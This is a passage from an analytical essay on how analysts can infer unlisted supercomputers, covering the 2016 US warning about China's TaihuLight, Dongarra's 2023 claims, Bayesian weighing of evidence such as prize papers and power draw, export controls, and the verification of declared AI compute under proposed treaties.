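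Jones thought the copies did less harm to comparisons between countries, since a reader can look up both the number of machines and the largest one. That is true for careful readers, but the headlines used only the number of machines.

### The 2016 warning

The second reading came from the American government. On 28 and 29 September 2016, about 60 people, 40 of them from government, mainly the NSA and the Energy Department (DOE), met in Maryland to discuss what China's TaihuLight, then first on the list, meant for the United States. ODNI (2012), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, had called the United States the world leader. NSA and DOE's new assessment, *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), called China a near-peer. Many participants thought China would lead as early as 2020 unless Washington acted, and they asked for about ten years of much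 higher spending.

They had looked beyond the ranking. TaihuLight was about three times as fast as the previous record holder, and they noted that three of that year's six Gordon Bell finalists had used Chinese machines, when China had never had a finalist before. They also recorded TaihuLight's weaknesses, including that it had little memory for its speed and reached only 0.3% of its peak on HPCG.

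Feldman (2017) argued in *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC* that the warning was overdone, because three American machines under construction would soon be faster and a single leading machine mattered little in the long run. Feldman also raised the possibility, without claiming to know, that the alarm was a tactic to attract funding. The suspicion is reasonable, because the two agencies that called the meeting buy such machines themselves. Some newspapers repeated the alarm anyway, including The Washington Times (2017), which quoted the warning that falling behind could significantly weaken America's nuclear deterrent.

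Both sides were partly right. The American machine Summit overtook TaihuLight in June 2018, 15 months after Feldman's article. But the meeting's forecast about China was good, and at most slightly early. If the reported HPL results are accurate, China had an exascale machine in March 2021, more than a year before the United States did. The participants' commercial fears have proved least accurate. They worried that cheaper Chinese designs might greatly reduce American suppliers' role, yet in November 2026 American chips ran four of the five exascale machines on the list. Washington built three exascale machines after the meeting, so nobody can say what would have happened if it had ignored the warning.

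The participants feared that the United States might overestimate or underestimate Chinese weapons if it could not judge the computing behind them. China's best machine was public when they wrote this, and the problem became harder once China stopped submitting machines to the rankings.

### Dongarra's claim in 2023

After visiting Beijing in 2023, Dongarra told the South China Morning Post that three Chinese exascale machines might already be running, more than in any other country. Ling's headline turned this into a claim that China's supercomputer power "may exceed all countries". Tom's Hardware then reported that a third machine was "apparently online", although the evidence had not improved since the interview.

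The broad claim was defensible for simulation. Adding OceanLight and Tianhe-3 to China's listed total for November 2021 gives 2.56 to 3.06 exaflops in FP64. Adding Frontier at its present speed to the American total for the same date gives about 2.35 exaflops. Smaller American machines that arrived before mid-2023 would have narrowed or closed the gap.

The claim was wrong about computing as a whole, because American companies already owned far more AI chips. Dongarra also said that China still produced the most supercomputers, but that is a statement about manufacturing. Chinese companies assemble machines for customers all over the world, and the ones sold abroad add nothing to China's own capacity.

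The third machine, supposedly Sugon's, is the weakest part of the account and the best-documented possible false alarm. No known prize paper has come from it since. It also cannot have been LineShine, because Dongarra later reported that LineShine's hardware was only starting development that year.

### Which other signs are worth most?

The table ranks the usual signs by how much each should change an analyst's mind about a particular hidden machine. The order is a judgement, and a detailed contract can be stronger evidence than a vague paper.

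| Rank | Sign | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prize paper describing a large run | The machine works and has at least a certain size | Users may have had only part of it |
| 2 | Procurement notice or contract | Buyer, supplier, price and sometimes purpose | Projects shrink, slip or die |
| 3 | Chip orders and deliveries | Somebody has the hardware | The chips may be spread over many sites |
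| 4 | Power connection or cooling plant | A large site exists | It may be an ordinary data centre |
| 5 | Remarks by officials or experts | An informed person believes it | Reporters repeat and enlarge them |

Prize papers come first because they are hard to fake. They must describe the hardware and results in enough detail to satisfy reviewers who know the field. In 2021 The Next Platform called such papers a possible "soft announce", a way to gain recognition without a listing. Suppose half of all civilian flagships lead to a paper, and an analyst would mistakenly find one for only 1 in 200 machines that don't exist. Finding a paper then multiplies the odds that a machine exists by 100, which raises a 50% probability to 99%. Finding none halves the odds, which lowers 50% to 33%. For a code-breaking machine, a missing paper is almost no evidence, because nobody would publish a paper about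 it.

Expert remarks are much weaker evidence. If experts would make such a remark in 80% of cases where the machine existed and 40% of cases where it didn't, the remark would double the odds that the machine exists, raising a 50% probability to 67%. For the supposed third Chinese machine, the remark and the missing paper would cancel out. These rates are invented, but an analyst who doesn't choose rates still assumes some implicitly.

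A procurement notice identifies the buyer, which chip and power records often do not. But it describes a plan, which may change, as Sugon's did after its 2019 blacklisting.

Chip records can set an upper limit on hidden computing power, which the Top500 cannot do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. It argues that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That remainder would limit the size of any hidden cluster. The limit would apply only to the kinds of chip in the data, and the data exclude the kinds used in OceanLight and LineShine.

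A site's power draw is good evidence of its size but poor evidence that it houses a supercomputer. The exascale machines on the list drew 16 to 42 megawatts during their HPL runs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, citing a program that recognised every data centre in its test above that size but missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. However, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 megawatts. If two in a thousand large sites held a secret supercomputer, an analyst who picked one at random would be wrong 99.8% of the time.

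### Export controls and budgets

Lockwood and Goodrich draw opposite conclusions about export controls from LineShine. Lockwood takes it as proof that the American bans failed to keep China from having world-leading computers. Goodrich told Clark that it exposed a loophole and that Washington should restrict general-purpose processors too. Goodrich also told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that the controls were useless.

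LineShine shows that the controls did not stop China from building one very fast computer for simulation. An analyst cannot tell from it how many such machines China would have built without them, or how many projects failed, so it does not settle the dispute for either side. The group that met in 2016 had already written that controls on supercomputer parts hurt American companies and did little to slow foreign rivals. To test that view, an analyst would need a fair sample of Chinese projects, including the failures. The controls make such a sample harder to get, because owners who fear sanctions publish less. When officials use public listings to choose targets, they also reduce the evidence for judging whether the policy works.

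Budget arguments have a similar weakness, because they use a listed Chinese machine as evidence that China is ahead and an unlisted one as evidence that China is hiding its lead. By Bayes' rule, if a Chinese entry at the top raises the estimate of Chinese strength, its absence must lower the estimate at least slightly. Clark notes that fast machines in China and Japan have regularly led the Energy Department and other American agencies to push for more money. A laboratory that wants a bigger computer would make a stronger case by saying which simulations it cannot run.

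### Agreements that rest on declared compute

Several proposals would replace voluntary listing with a duty to report. The United States briefly had such a duty under a 2023 executive order, which required cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, if their networks were also fast enough. The Commerce Department later proposed requiring regular reports on advanced AI models and computing clusters, according to Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order showed such reporting was practical, but nobody had an independent technical means of checking the reports.

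The American proposals of 2026 mostly concern data centres' use of electricity and water. In July the Office of Senator Warner (2026) called on operators to be fully open about both. A House bill introduced that month would have the Commerce Department survey what data centres consume, according to AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026). Another bill, from Warner, would give the NSA access to advanced AI models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, but that provision does not cover the machines.

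Power figures would help outsiders estimate the number of chips at a site. But if only American companies reported them, comparisons with China could become less accurate. Suppose the true American lead is 5 to 1. If reporting raised coverage of American capacity to 90% while coverage of Chinese capacity stayed at 20%, the data would show a lead of 22.5 to 1.

International proposals therefore combine declarations with checks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans under which chip makers and sellers would report transfers and cloud companies would report how much computing each customer used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a world registry of chip production, with inspectors checking entries against factory logs, customs papers and purchase records. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*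 (2025), owners would have to declare every cluster above a threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten give as 16 H100s. Authorities would check the declarations against supply records and look for undeclared sites from the air.

Sixteen H100s use about as much power as a few households at peak demand. Satellites can reliably detect clusters only from around 10,000 H100s, so analysts would need supply records and informants to find those in between. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could also declare a cluster but leave out some of its chips, and proposes hardware that would let inspectors confirm how many chips took part in a training run.

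A determined government could hide something much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Grid records might not reveal such a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which favours inspections, acknowledges that inspectors would have difficulty finding a well-guarded underwater site.

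Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that power and cooling would be manageable underwater but repairs would not. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians could not reach a sealed capsule on the seabed. Building the site would also be conspicuous, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely.

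An analyst can treat a failed search like an absent entry, replacing the submission rate with the chance of detection. If inspectors would find a hidden site 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 9%. If they would find it 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. Splitting a large cluster into small ones doesn't necessarily make it easier to hide. With 100 sites and an independent 10% chance of finding each, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. At 1% per site, they would still have a 63% chance. Splitting helps only if the inspectors' methods cannot detect small sites at all, or if all the sites share the same effective disguise.

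A treaty's definitions could exclude more computing power than countries conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers AI accelerators but not general-purpose processors. LineShine, the fastest computer on the Top500, has no accelerators, yet its peak 16-bit performance equals that of about 11,000 H100s. A treaty limited to accelerators would not require China to declare it.

Governments would also need a reason to declare honestly. Fear of sanctions probably helped keep Chinese machines off the Top500, and a treaty register would contain much more detail. Teague and colleagues point out that deterrence strategies also depend on locating a rival's computers, so a register of sites could guide sabotage as well as inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, but acknowledge that these may stop an agreement before technical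 limits do.
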